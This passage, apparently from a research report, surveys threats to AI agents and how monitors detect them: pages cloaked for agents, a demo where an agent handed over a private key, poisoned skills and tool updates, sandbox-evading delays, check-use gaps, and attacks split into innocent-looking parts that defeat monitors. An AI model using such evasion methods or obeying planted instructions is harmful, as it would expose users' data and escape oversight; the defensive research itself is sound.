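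The other demonstration, described in *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) for the security company JFrog, involved the theft of a private key. Zychlinski set up an internal test site that showed human visitors technical documentation but showed agents a page that required them to first provide a private key from the user's computer. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zychlinski doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't tell how reliable the attack was.

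Chen and colleagues looked for such differences on real sites in October 2026. They opened pages on 4,705 of the most popular sites under 15 different names, including those of AI agents, while keeping the software and network address the same. Each round included three visits under the name of the Chrome browser. They used two of these to measure how much the page varied by itself and the third to measure how often the method raised a false alarm. The table shows some of the results.

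| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused the visitor | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, as a test for false alarms | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic's agent) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI's agent) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Refusals were common, but most seem to have happened because the visitor had not proved its identity. Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses the company's published addresses, received 77% of 180 pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Altered pages were much rarer, and most of the alterations also affected the unknown bot. Only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points were specific to AI names. But an altered page is harder for an agent to notice than a refusal, and it can change what the user learns. When a site had removed part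 of a page, AI models' answers based on that version differed materially from answers based on the browser's version far more often than the differences between two ordinary visits would explain.

Four sites served text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. Three of them sent documentation or notes meant for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent a page with a bank's sponsored text to every visitor with an AI name, while browsers and Google's search crawler received the publisher's page without that text. This is an observed case of a site using separate content to steer agents, though for advertising rather than theft. Chen and colleagues also cite 2026 reports of a defamatory biography and decoy pages that went only to AI visitors.

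The survey covered the world's most popular sites, which criminals seldom run, so it provides little evidence about what criminals do. It would also miss any site that changes its pages only for agents with a verified identity, because the researchers could not send requests from an AI company's own addresses.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published by Unit 42 in March 2026, reports instructions to AI systems on live websites, including attempts to make agents send money, delete data or approve a fraudulent advertisement. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was merely to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. The instructions were planted in ordinary pages, often where people would not notice them, and the report does not describe separate pages for agents.

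One of these pages also illustrates a very short gap between check and use. It advertised a scam product, contained 24 attempts to influence an AI reviewer, and assembled some of the text only after a delay, when an initial scan would already have finished. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against an ad checker in actual use. Its findings show that people are trying to manipulate agents through web pages, but not how often they succeed.

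### What carries over to monitoring agents

A monitor has to inspect the content the agent received. Suppose an agent opens a supplier's page, and a separate scanner then opens the same address to check whether the page is safe. The scanner arrives later and from a different network, may follow a different redirect, and has not clicked through the agent's earlier pages, so it can have all the problems that phishing crawlers have. A difference between the two copies would not prove an attack. Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison, without correcting for normal variation, flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

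But defenders can use the agent's own log, which a phishing crawler lacks, to record the content that arrived as well as the address. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the address is part of the action aₜ and the page is the observation oₜ. A monitor that reads oₜ from the log doesn't visit the site itself, so it doesn't have to imitate the agent, and the site cannot send it a different page. If the agent opens the same address at steps 3 and 30, the log contains both versions.

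Checking the page an agent received works only if the developer saves its content and gives it to a monitor. A log of addresses doesn't show what the pages contained, and a log of the agent's summaries reveals a problem only if the agent noticed it. The monitor can read the page only after the request has gone out, but it can still act before the agent's next step. That is soon enough if the harm would come from what the agent does with the page, but too late if the request itself sent private data to the site.

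The log is less useful when the cloaking targets the agent. In SPLX's test, it would have contained a plausible résumé for a strong candidate, and even a monitor that read every word would have had no reason to flag it. Detecting the cloaking requires a second copy of the page, fetched by a visitor that the site does not recognise as an AI agent. In Zychlinski's test, by contrast, the page contained an explicit request for a private key, and the agent's next action was to hand it over. A monitor with both steps in its observation window could have stopped the handover without knowing what human visitors saw.

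The rates from web security do not apply directly to agents. The 11.7% for search results comes from a few subjects that attract fraud, and the 31.3% in *CrawlPhish* is a share of sites that people had already reported as phishing. An agent that looks up train times or reads software documentation will probably open such pages far less often. An estimate for agents would have to be based on the pages they open in their own work, which could be collected from their logs.

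## Software and tools that turn harmful after inspection

A web page's owner can change it at any time. A downloaded program can also turn harmful after inspection, even though the inspector can examine the same file that the user will run. The program may fetch more code later, wait before doing harm, or receive an update after someone has approved it. Agents face these problems too, because they run software, install packages and rely on tools that other people maintain.

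### Staging

Staging splits a harmful program into parts. The first part does little or no harm itself and brings in the rest later. Analysts call it a downloader if it fetches the next part from the internet, and a dropper if it carries the next part inside it and writes it to the disk. With a downloader, the code that steals passwords or encrypts files is not yet on the computer when a scanner examines the first file, so no scan of that file can find it.

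A scanner that treated downloading as a warning sign would also flag harmless software, since many installers are small programs that fetch the rest of the product. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found signs of network activity in 51% of the malicious programs that finished running within a minute and 67% of the harmless ones that did.

Staging also works with plain text. A skill is a text file that tells an agent how to do a kind of task, and it may link to further instructions on the web. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a harmless fake skill as a test. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reached 26,000 agents, a count that comes from AIR, which sells security products. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that AIR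 changed the content behind the skill's link after the checks. The scanners had examined the skill file, which never changed, and not the new instructions at the link.

### The time limit of a sandbox

Analysts can also run a suspect program in a sandbox, a sealed computer that keeps it from doing damage outside, and record what it does. This exposes some staged programs, because the first part may fetch the second during the recording. But thousands of other files also need testing, so each run has a time limit, which acts as an observation window measured in minutes instead of steps.

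Küchler and colleagues measured how long real sandboxes run by submitting a harmless test program that reported back every ten seconds. Over a month, 32 sandboxes analysed it, typically for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Published research used run times from 30 seconds to an hour, and few papers explained the choice.

To measure how much a short time limit leaves out, the researchers collected 86,019 malicious and 14,014 harmless Windows programs between November 2019 and May 2020. They took each malicious program on the day it first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. The harmless programs had been submitted at least six months earlier, and no antivirus product had ever flagged them. The researchers ran each program for up to 15 minutes. If a program wrote a new file to disk and ran it, they restarted the 15-minute limit so that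 the later stage had time to run.

They recorded each piece of code the first time it ran, and every system call, which is a request to the operating system, such as to open a file. They also trained a classifier to tell malicious programs from harmless ones using the system calls. For each recording length, the table shows how much of the code seen in 15 minutes had already appeared and how well the classifier did. The classifier test used 7,500 programs that ran for at least five minutes.

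| Time watched | Code seen, as a share of the 15-minute total | Classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 0.968 |
| 2 minutes | about 99% | 0.967 |
| 3 minutes | 99% | 0.965 |
| 10 minutes | 99.8% | 0.966 |

One reason for the early plateau is that most programs had stopped by then. Of the malicious programs that ran properly, 72% finished within two minutes. But the programs that were still running after 15 minutes had also shown over 90% of their code in the first minute. They kept making system calls at a steady rate, mostly from code that had already run. Ransomware, for example, opens and encrypts one file after another with the same few instructions, so an analyst learns almost nothing more after watching it encrypt the first few files.

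The classifier did not benefit from the extra minutes either. Its AUROC was 0.968 when it used only the first minute, but between 0.907 and 0.914 when it used only the second, third, fourth or fifth. Küchler and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of about two minutes for most classification work, adjusted for how much the sandbox slows programs down. They argue that watching more programs briefly is a better use of computing power than watching fewer for longer.

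This is the best evidence for a short observation window, and it comes from a field with decades of experience. If harmful agent runs behaved like these programs, a monitor that read only the beginning would do very well.

### What the short run leaves out

The percentages in the table are shares of what appeared within 15 minutes, so they don't measure behaviour that would have started after an hour or code that never ran. A single run typically executed only 10% to 40% of a program's code. One family of banking malware looked for particular programs to attack and quit when it found none of them in the sandbox, so watching it for longer would have revealed nothing more.

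The researchers also left out about a tenth of the programs because they did too little to analyse. Some of these were broken or lacked a component they needed, while others may have detected the sandbox. The results therefore describe only malware that ran properly in the sandbox, which probably makes short observation windows look somewhat more effective than they are.

Some programs deliberately paused before continuing. The researchers' sandbox skipped these pauses but recorded their length, which showed what an ordinary sandbox would have missed. About 3.1% of the malicious programs paused for more than three minutes in total, and 2.3% for more than ten. Raising the time limit from three minutes to ten would therefore have outlasted the pauses of only about a quarter of that 3.1%, and would have more than tripled the running time for any program that kept going. Skipping the pauses works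 for all of these programs, but only four of the 32 sandboxes did so.

These programs are only two or three per cent of harmful programs, but they make up a much larger share of the ones that get through. If 30 of 1,000 harmful programs wait until the sandbox has stopped, and the sandbox catches 95% of the other 970, it misses the 30 delayed programs and about 49 others. Delayed programs are then 3% of the original group but 38% of the ones that pass, so any later check faces a group that is harder to detect than the one the sandbox inspected.

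In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect on real computers. Antivirus software there applies behavioural detection only to programs that simpler checks could not settle. At a 1% false positive rate, detectors that caught about 95% of malware in standard sandbox tests caught about 60% once the researchers adjusted for this harder mix, and about 17% when judging recordings from users' own computers. Much of the second drop comes from differences between sandboxes and real computers, so the 17% does not measure delayed behaviour alone. Still, the results show that a high score in the first minutes of a sandbox run, such as the 0.968 above, can greatly overstate how well a detector works in use.

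The result also depends on what counts as new behaviour. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Rossow and colleagues ran malware for up to an hour. In the first five minutes, they observed 95% of the network protocols the programs used, but only 23.6% of the machines they contacted. A program can use the same code to contact one server after another, so a measure based on new code would count the first contact and ignore the rest. The destination often matters most to someone monitoring an agent. In the shared-folder case, creating a link for a colleague and creating one for the whole internet might be the same tool call with one setting changed.

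A more recent study, *The rhythm of execution* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that longer observation brings smaller and smaller gains. It estimated a 9.2% probability of learning something new about a program after three minutes, and 7.4% after five. A press release about the study, Higher Education Press' *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection*, adds that the researchers analysed 111,747 samples and that the probability was still 5.6% after ten minutes. The first three minutes yielded over 90% of the useful information, so the study recommends stopping after three to five. But the probability falls by less than half between three and ten minutes, so stopping early may not satisfy a defender who worries mainly about rare, serious harm.

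It is less clear whether malware is getting better at hiding from analysis. *A systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors* examined 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019 and found that the prevalence of samples that try to hinder analysis rose only slightly, by 12%. That figure covers all methods of hindering analysis, so it cannot show whether delays in particular became more common.

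Running a program on more computers can reveal more than running it for longer on one. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, by Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, analysed 7.6 million recordings of program runs from 5.4 million real computers. For at least half of the malware, 30% of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines. File names from a single run matched 82% of the same program's other runs on average, and file names from three machines matched about 90%. The paper also recommends running a sample again after about three weeks, although running it on a second machine usually revealed more than running it on a second date.

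### Updates to approved software

An update replaces the file that was inspected, and many programs install updates without asking the user to approve the software again. Even if the original inspection was thorough and its verdict correct, it applied to a different version.

The best-known case involving agent tools is postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email through the service Postmark. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 to npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, and that the developer imitated its name and built trust over 15 versions before releasing the harmful one. OSV's public record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as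 malicious on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version came out.

The package's reach is uncertain. The Hacker News reports a total of 1,643 downloads, while Koi, the security company that discovered the change, reports 1,500 a week. Both could be true, since the package was online for less than two weeks. Koi also estimates that about 300 organisations were using it and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked every day, but these estimates depend on its assumptions that 20% of the downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The package also may not have earned trust slowly. If The Hacker News has the upload date right, all 15 clean versions came out within about two days.

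A monitor that followed the agent's whole run would probably have missed the theft, because reading a full trajectory helps only if the harm leaves a trace in it. The agent asked the tool to email a named person, and the tool did. The tool sent the extra copy itself, so the copy appeared in neither the agent's request (aₜ) nor the ordinary confirmation that came back (oₜ). The evidence was in the email logs, which Koi advises users to check.

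Deleting the package from npm stopped new downloads but left the installed copies running. An organisation that had checked version 1.0.15 and found nothing wrong needed some other way to learn that its tool had changed.

A similar case involved an extension, a program that adds features to another program. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the code editor Cursor's own marketplace offered tampered copies of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The affected releases were versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS. The extension collected information about the computer and tried to open a connection that would let outsiders reach it, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's official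 channels were unaffected.

The tampered versions exposed people who updated an extension they already used as well as those who installed it for the first time. Unlike postmark-mcp, this was a real and widely known product, so checking the developer's reputation would not have helped. Neither report says how many people installed the tampered versions.

Attackers have also copied popular skills and added harmful code later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by the security firm Zenity Labs in which one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The download count is not a count of victims, since some people may have downloaded a skill before the harmful code was added, or never used it.

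### Most changes are ordinary

Raising an alarm whenever an approved tool changes would also flag legitimate updates. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and late versions of tools on MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with extra tools. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) looked at servers with more than one version in the public registry and found that 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same name. In 4.2% of cases, the server had moved to a different host, and the registry had no way to notify existing users.

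*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a much lower rate of change from Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers for 88.6 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. The difference comes largely from what each study counted. Bharti included servers that had never published a second version, and a server can change what it does without rewriting its description. Bharti also found that the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, so an organisation's workload would depend heavily on which tools it had installed.

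None of these studies counted attacks. If nearly all changes are harmless, nearly all alarms about changes will be false, and reviewers will soon approve changes by habit. Comparing the old and new versions would give a reviewer more information. For postmark-mcp, the comparison would have shown a single new line that added a recipient to every email.

Version numbers do not reliably reveal changes either. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers at intervals of days to weeks. From 22 days onward, seven tools behaved differently than at the start, although every server still reported its original version. The changes need not have been malicious, but a user who had approved that version would have had no notice of them. Even a lock on the exact reviewed code can fail. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that four major coding agents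 did not verify that the plugin code they loaded matched the version they had locked.

### The check-use gap inside an agent's run

With an update, weeks may pass between inspection and use, but the same kind of gap can open between two steps of a single run. Suppose that before moving the price file, the agent checks who can open the shared folder and finds only the project team. A colleague then gives an outside partner access, and a moment later the agent moves the file, relying on an answer that is no longer true. The agent's trajectory doesn't include the colleague's change, so a monitor reading it would see a careful check followed by a reasonable action.

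Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It has long been known in operating systems, where a program may check a file and then open it after someone has replaced it. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), credits Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the first study of the flaw specifically in agents based on language models. The review also reports that later work found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

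Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark from AgentDojo, whose tasks involve banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed tasks that needed only one tool call and tasks about planted instructions, which left 66 of the original 97. They checked these by hand and found that in 56 of them, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it not having changed.

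The number measures how often agents' work depends on earlier observations, not how often anything goes wrong. Nobody changed the calendar or the inbox during these tasks. Most such changes would be harmless in practice, and might cause nothing worse than a double booking.

The researchers tried three defences. One rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and use it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests were too specific to allow many different plans.

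Another defence was a monitor that followed the sequence of tool calls. An AI model first used the tools' descriptions to list pairs of calls that could form a risky check and use. If the agent was about to complete such a pair, the monitor would stop the call and alert the user. On AgentDojo's reference solutions, the monitor had a recall of 25% and an AUROC of 0.62. On the agent's own plans, recall fell to 14% and the AUROC to 0.57, not much better than chance. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to the monitor's limited information, which covered what each tool did in general but not what the user had asked for or why the agent was making the call.

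The remaining defence combined two calls into one tool, so the agent no longer paused to reason between them. In the Slack tasks, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, leaving much less time for something to change. But it works only when the second call can follow immediately. In the shared-folder case, about twenty steps of other work separate the file's move from the public link, and no combined tool could sensibly cover all of them.

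With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to show that the defences work. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which cover 83% of the tasks. A detector with 14% recall would find about eight of those 55, or 12% of all 66 tasks, so the figure may include only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected. Lilienthal and Hong do not say so, but if the figure is limited in this way, the true rate with all three defences could be much higher than 8%.

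### Where the comparison with malware fails

Malware authors decide in advance what their programs should do, including any delayed theft that a sandbox misses. Even if the program waits for commands from a remote server, someone has written the code that will carry them out. Analysts can copy that code, take it apart and run it again under different conditions.

An agent can do harm that nobody planned. In the near miss at Anthropic described earlier, the agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site because an upload to an internal drive had failed. An inspector who examined the agent before the upload failed would have found no hidden second stage, because the harmful action was a response to that failure.

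Lilienthal and Hong also point out that the classic protections against check-use flaws are designed for programs whose code, interfaces and execution path are fixed, whereas an agent makes a new plan for each request and mixes tool calls with reasoning in ordinary language. An engineer can lock a file between two known instructions in a program, but doing this for an agent is much harder because nobody knows beforehand which step will rely on which earlier observation.

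This also means the two-minute rule for sandboxes doesn't carry over to agents. New behaviour levels off early in malware because a program has limited code and soon starts repeating it. An agent can write a command at step 200 that it has never used before, so there is no reason to expect a similar plateau. Repeating the run is also less informative for agents. Running malware on three machines shows more of what one fixed program can do, but an agent given the same task again may take a different route, so a harmless second run would not show that the first was harmless.

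Unplanned harm is easier to monitor in one respect. Someone who writes a malicious program can find out how long sandboxes usually run and make the program wait longer. An agent that drifts into harm by mistake doesn't time its actions this way, so a check at a random late step has a fair chance of coming at the right moment. This advantage disappears if an attacker has planted instructions for the agent in a web page, a skill or a tool, because the attacker can plan when the harm happens.

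## Harm that appears only when steps are combined

Some harmful runs contain no part that is harmful by itself. In the shared-folder case, moving the file and creating the public link were both ordinary actions, but together they caused the disclosure. A delayed program or a tampered update, by contrast, contains a harmful part that an inspector can find by looking at the right moment.

### Right about every step, wrong about the run

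*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which three agents each hold one table of data. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match them to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, has no diagnosed heart condition, and is probably worried about his heart. Each answer reveals very little, so an agent that considers only the question it is asked has no good reason to refuse.

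The researchers tested agents on 119 scenarios that included both sensitive and harmless inferences. With two of the three models they tried, agents that simply reasoned about each question blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive ones. When the agents pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90%. Pooling may not explain all of this improvement, because agents that kept their histories to themselves but estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted blocked 89% to 97%. However, harmless inferences succeeded only 53% to 62% of the time with these agents, compared with 66% to 70% under pooling. The attacker received a correct plan in every scenario, so the test measures leakage under unusually bad conditions.

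*SciTrace* (2026) found the same pattern in AI agents that do scientific research. In 18 biology tasks and 16 chemistry tasks, a monitor approved every tool call, but GPT-4o rated the full run unsafe. In one biology task, the agent looked up a pathogen's genome and then its antibiotic-resistance genes, and then requested a protein structure prediction. Microbiologists do all of this for good reasons, so GPT-4o's rating does not prove that the monitor was wrong in every case.

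Hu and Wang give this kind of harm a formal definition. Let x₁, …, x_K be the parts, v(xᵢ) what the monitor sees of part i, and C(x₁, …, x_K) the object they form together. Let h be 1 for something harmful and 0 otherwise. The parts are "locally benign" if

h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every i, but h(C(x₁, …, x_K)) = 1

A monitor that judges each step separately can judge every step correctly and still miss the attack. Training it to judge single steps more accurately would not help, because those judgments are already correct.

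A monitor may still succeed when each part is harmless on its own, because the parts may differ from ordinary traffic, perhaps in their wording or length, and the monitor can learn to recognise the difference. It is bound to fail only if the parts also look like ordinary traffic, in which case the total variation distance described earlier is close to zero.

### Splitting a task and removing its clues

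Hu and Wang built a testbed to separate these two situations. Every attack ended in a program that would send stolen data to an outsider. The researchers spread each attack over messages from three agents and varied only how much evidence a single message showed. The table gives AUROCs for three monitors.

| What a single message shows | Monitor that traces data from source to destination | Monitor that judges the text of each message | Monitor that sees the parts combined |
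|---|---|---|---|
| A visible path from the data to the outside | 1.00 | 0.86–0.87 | 1.00 |
| No visible path, but odd-looking text | 0.50 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Increasingly natural text | 0.50 | 0.60–0.71 | 1.00 |

Each of the first two monitors still worked on the split attack as long as the messages contained the kind of clue it relied on, but worked less well or failed once that clue disappeared.

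The last column is a control, because the researchers had planted a marker that identified which messages belonged together. It shows that the combined messages still contained the evidence, but a real monitor would have to find it without the marker. The monitor in the middle column was a simple one based on text statistics. On a related set of attacks, it scored no better than chance, while a check for program code in single messages scored 1.000. The parts of those attacks therefore looked harmless only to a monitor that didn't check for code.

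The stronger evidence comes from a trained detector that ships with AgentDojo, the benchmark for planted instructions. When the researchers only split the attacks into parts, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. After they also removed the remaining clues, its AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is roughly chance. It gave the attack parts an average score of 0.046, nearly the same as the 0.049 it gave ordinary tool outputs. It caught no attacks, even when the permitted false positive rate was raised from 1% to 10%.

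Joining the parts into one text left the detector's AUROC at about 0.50. The detector still processed the text as one long passage and had no way to identify how the parts were related. Another monitor, which scored whether the parts could be grouped and ordered to form a single object, had an AUROC of 1.000. This perfect score probably depends on the harmless traffic in the test. Real agents often write documents or software in pieces that are meant to fit together, and a monitor that flagged every such set would raise many false alarms.

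### What a complete view still missed

Hu and Wang then gave several monitors all the parts of 50 attacks. They chose a model that carried out every attack when nothing stopped it, and set the monitors to flag about 5% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor did | Attacks caught out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Judged each part separately | 0 |
| Read all the parts together as they stood | 0 |
| Tried common ways of decoding them | 0 |
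| Had an AI model guess what the parts would form | 6 |
| Applied AgentDojo's trained detector to the full record | 10 |
| Decoded the combined parts with a method it had been given | 50 |

The monitor in the last row is not a practical defence, because a defender would seldom know the method in advance. But its result shows that the monitors that failed had all the evidence in their observation window, in a form they could not read.

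The AI model detected more than its six catches suggest. Before proposing a reconstruction, it also labeled the parts as suspicious or not, and it labeled them suspicious in 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless runs. Used alone, that label would have an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.52 for the score Hu and Wang computed from the reconstructions. Reading the parts together therefore provided some evidence, but few developers could use a monitor that flags a third of harmless runs.

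A monitor trained only on harmless traffic was closer to being usable. It looked for signs of program code in the combined text and had an average AUROC of 0.874 across several kinds of attack. But at a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only a quarter of the attacks. When the harmless runs included real programming work, its AUROC fell to 0.09 because it scored ordinary code as more suspicious than the attacks, so it would be worse than guessing for a coding agent. It also failed on a harmful instruction written in plain language, with an AUROC of 0.41.

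Hu and Wang limit their main claim to three parts within one run and to one kind of harm, a program that sends out data. They leave longer runs, different numbers of parts, and harm that doesn't involve code to later work.

A supplementary test that varied the number of parts also complicates the paper's explanation. The monitor that judged single parts had an AUROC of 0.972 with ten parts but exactly 0 with two, three or five. An AUROC of 0 means that it rated every attack as less suspicious than every harmless run, so reversing its scores would have separated them perfectly. The parts evidently differed from ordinary traffic, so the monitor's failure with two, three or five parts was not the unavoidable kind that the theory describes.

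### When length gives the answer away

Hu and Wang also warn that a monitor can score well on a benchmark without recognising harm. Their example is *R-Judge* (2024), a set of multi-turn agent records that trained annotators labelled safe or unsafe. A classifier given only the length of each record had an AUROC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier given the full records. Its AUROC was still 0.895 on subject areas left out of its training. When the researchers gave the attacks the same lengths as harmless records, the AUROC fell to 0.500.

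On a benchmark like this one, a whole-trajectory monitor could score much better than a first-step monitor just because it has access to the run's length, even if the content of the additional steps didn't help. Matching the lengths reduced the AUROC of Hu and Wang's wider view from 0.775 to 0.671. When they compared content alone, the wider view scored 0.618 and a monitor of single steps scored 0.341. The wider view still did better, but because its score was low, Hu and Wang call the benchmark borderline and base their main argument on the testbed.

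### Harmful requests divided into innocent subtasks

A single user can also divide a harmful task into requests that each seem innocent. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, studied this with 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment. Dividing the tasks reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%, so the agent's own refusals offered little protection. The researchers then used general-purpose AI models as monitors to infer the user's intention from the subtasks.

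The best monitors were right up to 86% of the time. This figure combines missed harmful tasks with false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often the monitors flagged harmless tasks. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, a monitor that caught every harmful task and flagged 28% of the harmless ones would also be right 86% of the time.

The monitors were much less accurate on the subtasks than on the same harmful task stated openly, and adding unrelated harmless subtasks drastically reduced their accuracy. Simple prompt changes and combining several monitors did not reliably help. More capable models were not necessarily better monitors, although the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

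*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes and reuses DecomposedHarm, a larger collection that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It includes 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks. Each harmful task is split into three to thirteen requests, typically seven, and people checked the splits. Chen and colleagues used cumulative monitors, which reread all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives and estimate the probability that they serve a harmful goal. These monitors did better than ones that read each request alone, and they still performed well when run on cheap models.

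DecomposedHarm contains only the users' requests, so Pramod and colleagues had an AI model write the agent's actions and the tools' results. A monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUROC of 0.904, and one that read the full history had 0.960. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, reading the full history raised recall from 78% to 96%. It also raised AUROC by 0.033 to 0.089 on all nine AI models where they compared the two.

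A score of 0.904 is high for a monitor with no memory, which suggests that most of these tasks resemble Hu and Wang's plainly split attacks, in which the parts still contain clues. In one run, the agent writes an email that tricks employees into revealing their passwords, sends it, and logs in with a stolen password long before it mails the company's financial data to an outsider. A monitor that checks each step without any history has several chances to notice this, but one that checks only the first step has none, because the run begins with a web search for the company's employee portal.

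Adding harmless requests mattered much less here than in the workshop paper. AUROC changed by at most 0.012, and recall fell by one to five percentage points. Newer monitors may explain the difference, as may the agent's actions, which can show a purpose that isn't clear from the requests. The data could also be too easy, because the model that wrote the actions was given the harmful goal and sometimes started working toward it early. But when the researchers withheld the goal from the model in 50 tasks, the monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 when the model had the goal.

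Even with the full history, a monitor's success depended on what it was asked to judge. Pramod and colleagues had one monitor judge whether the tasks, taken together, were malicious, and had another use the same history to rate the agent's current action. On the divided tasks, the two performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On runs where a tool result contained planted instructions, the first monitor's AUROC was 0.521 and the second's was 0.985. The harmless runs also contained planted instructions, which the agent ignored, so a monitor that looks for malice anywhere in the history finds it in both harmful and harmless runs.

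On nine of the ten models tested, the first monitor also wrongly flagged 82% to 99% of the runs in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. It usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10, perhaps because a message that names a fraud and declines to help looks like confirmation that fraud was the aim.

A false positive rate of 10% is also high for real use. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no workable alarm threshold. Pramod and colleagues also cite research on agents with a hidden side task, where a longer history helped only if the monitor tracked how suspicious signs built up.

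### Carrying earlier evidence into the next action

All these monitors judge what a user or agent has already written. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDiR, a method that uses the history to influence which action the agent proposes. It is meant for conversations in which a user spreads a harmful task over several requests. In one example, the user's last request is only to run two helper functions, but the earlier turns show that together these functions delete files.

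Before each action, ReDiR processes the trajectory twice. In the first pass, the agent's own model runs with a small set of extra weights and reads the record so far, followed by eight learned vectors. The model's outputs at those eight positions form a compact summary of the risk, Zₜ, made of numbers instead of words. In the second pass, the extra weights are off, and the original model chooses its output yₜ after reading both the record, Xₜ, and the summary:

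yₜ ~ f([Xₜ ; Zₜ])

The agent then acts, the record grows, and ReDiR computes a new summary. Evidence from step 2 can therefore still affect the choice at step 22, even if nothing in between looks suspicious.

A model may recognise a harmful task when it is stated openly but miss it when it arrives in pieces, and the training makes use of this difference. Dai and colleagues stated each of 55 harmful tasks involving files in a single request and collected the model's own safe responses, in which it ended the task. They then trained the extra weights and the eight vectors to produce the same response to the divided version. Another part of the training kept the model's behaviour on harmless tasks close to the original.

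The table shows how often attacks succeeded across three models. MAGE, the strongest competing defence on divided tasks, uses a separate model that keeps a memory of safety-relevant events and judges each action before it runs.

| Test | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 divided tasks | 48.2–65.8% | 20.3–34.2% | 0.0–7.9% |
| The 295 tasks with tools absent from training | 41.0–63.4% | 15.9–33.6% | 0.0–6.8% |
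| Planted instructions in AgentDojo | 4.1–20.7% | 0.5–1.2% | 3.5–13.1% |

The middle row gives the fairest test of ReDiR, since the 365 tasks include the 55 used in training. ReDiR succeeded with eight unfamiliar kinds of tool, including databases and online shops, which suggests that it learned something more general than file commands.

On AgentDojo, ReDiR was much worse than MAGE at stopping attacks, but it let agents complete more of their legitimate work. A planted instruction usually arrives whole in one tool result, so a method trained to combine evidence across turns may help less there.

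ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The researchers also inserted up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one to see whether a longer history would make the attack harder to detect. Two or three of 30 attacks succeeded with the added requests, compared with two without them.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary online interface can't add it. Using a smaller model for the first pass saved computation but let five of 30 attacks through. The matching model stopped all 30, with each action taking 16% to 24% longer than without a defence. People can't read the risk summary, so a reviewer who wants to know why the agent stopped has only the agent's own explanation.

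Showing a monitor more steps helps only if it can relate the steps to one another and read what they contain. In the shared-folder case, a monitor that saw all 22 steps would still have to connect the public link to the file moved at step 2 and detect that the file held unannounced prices.

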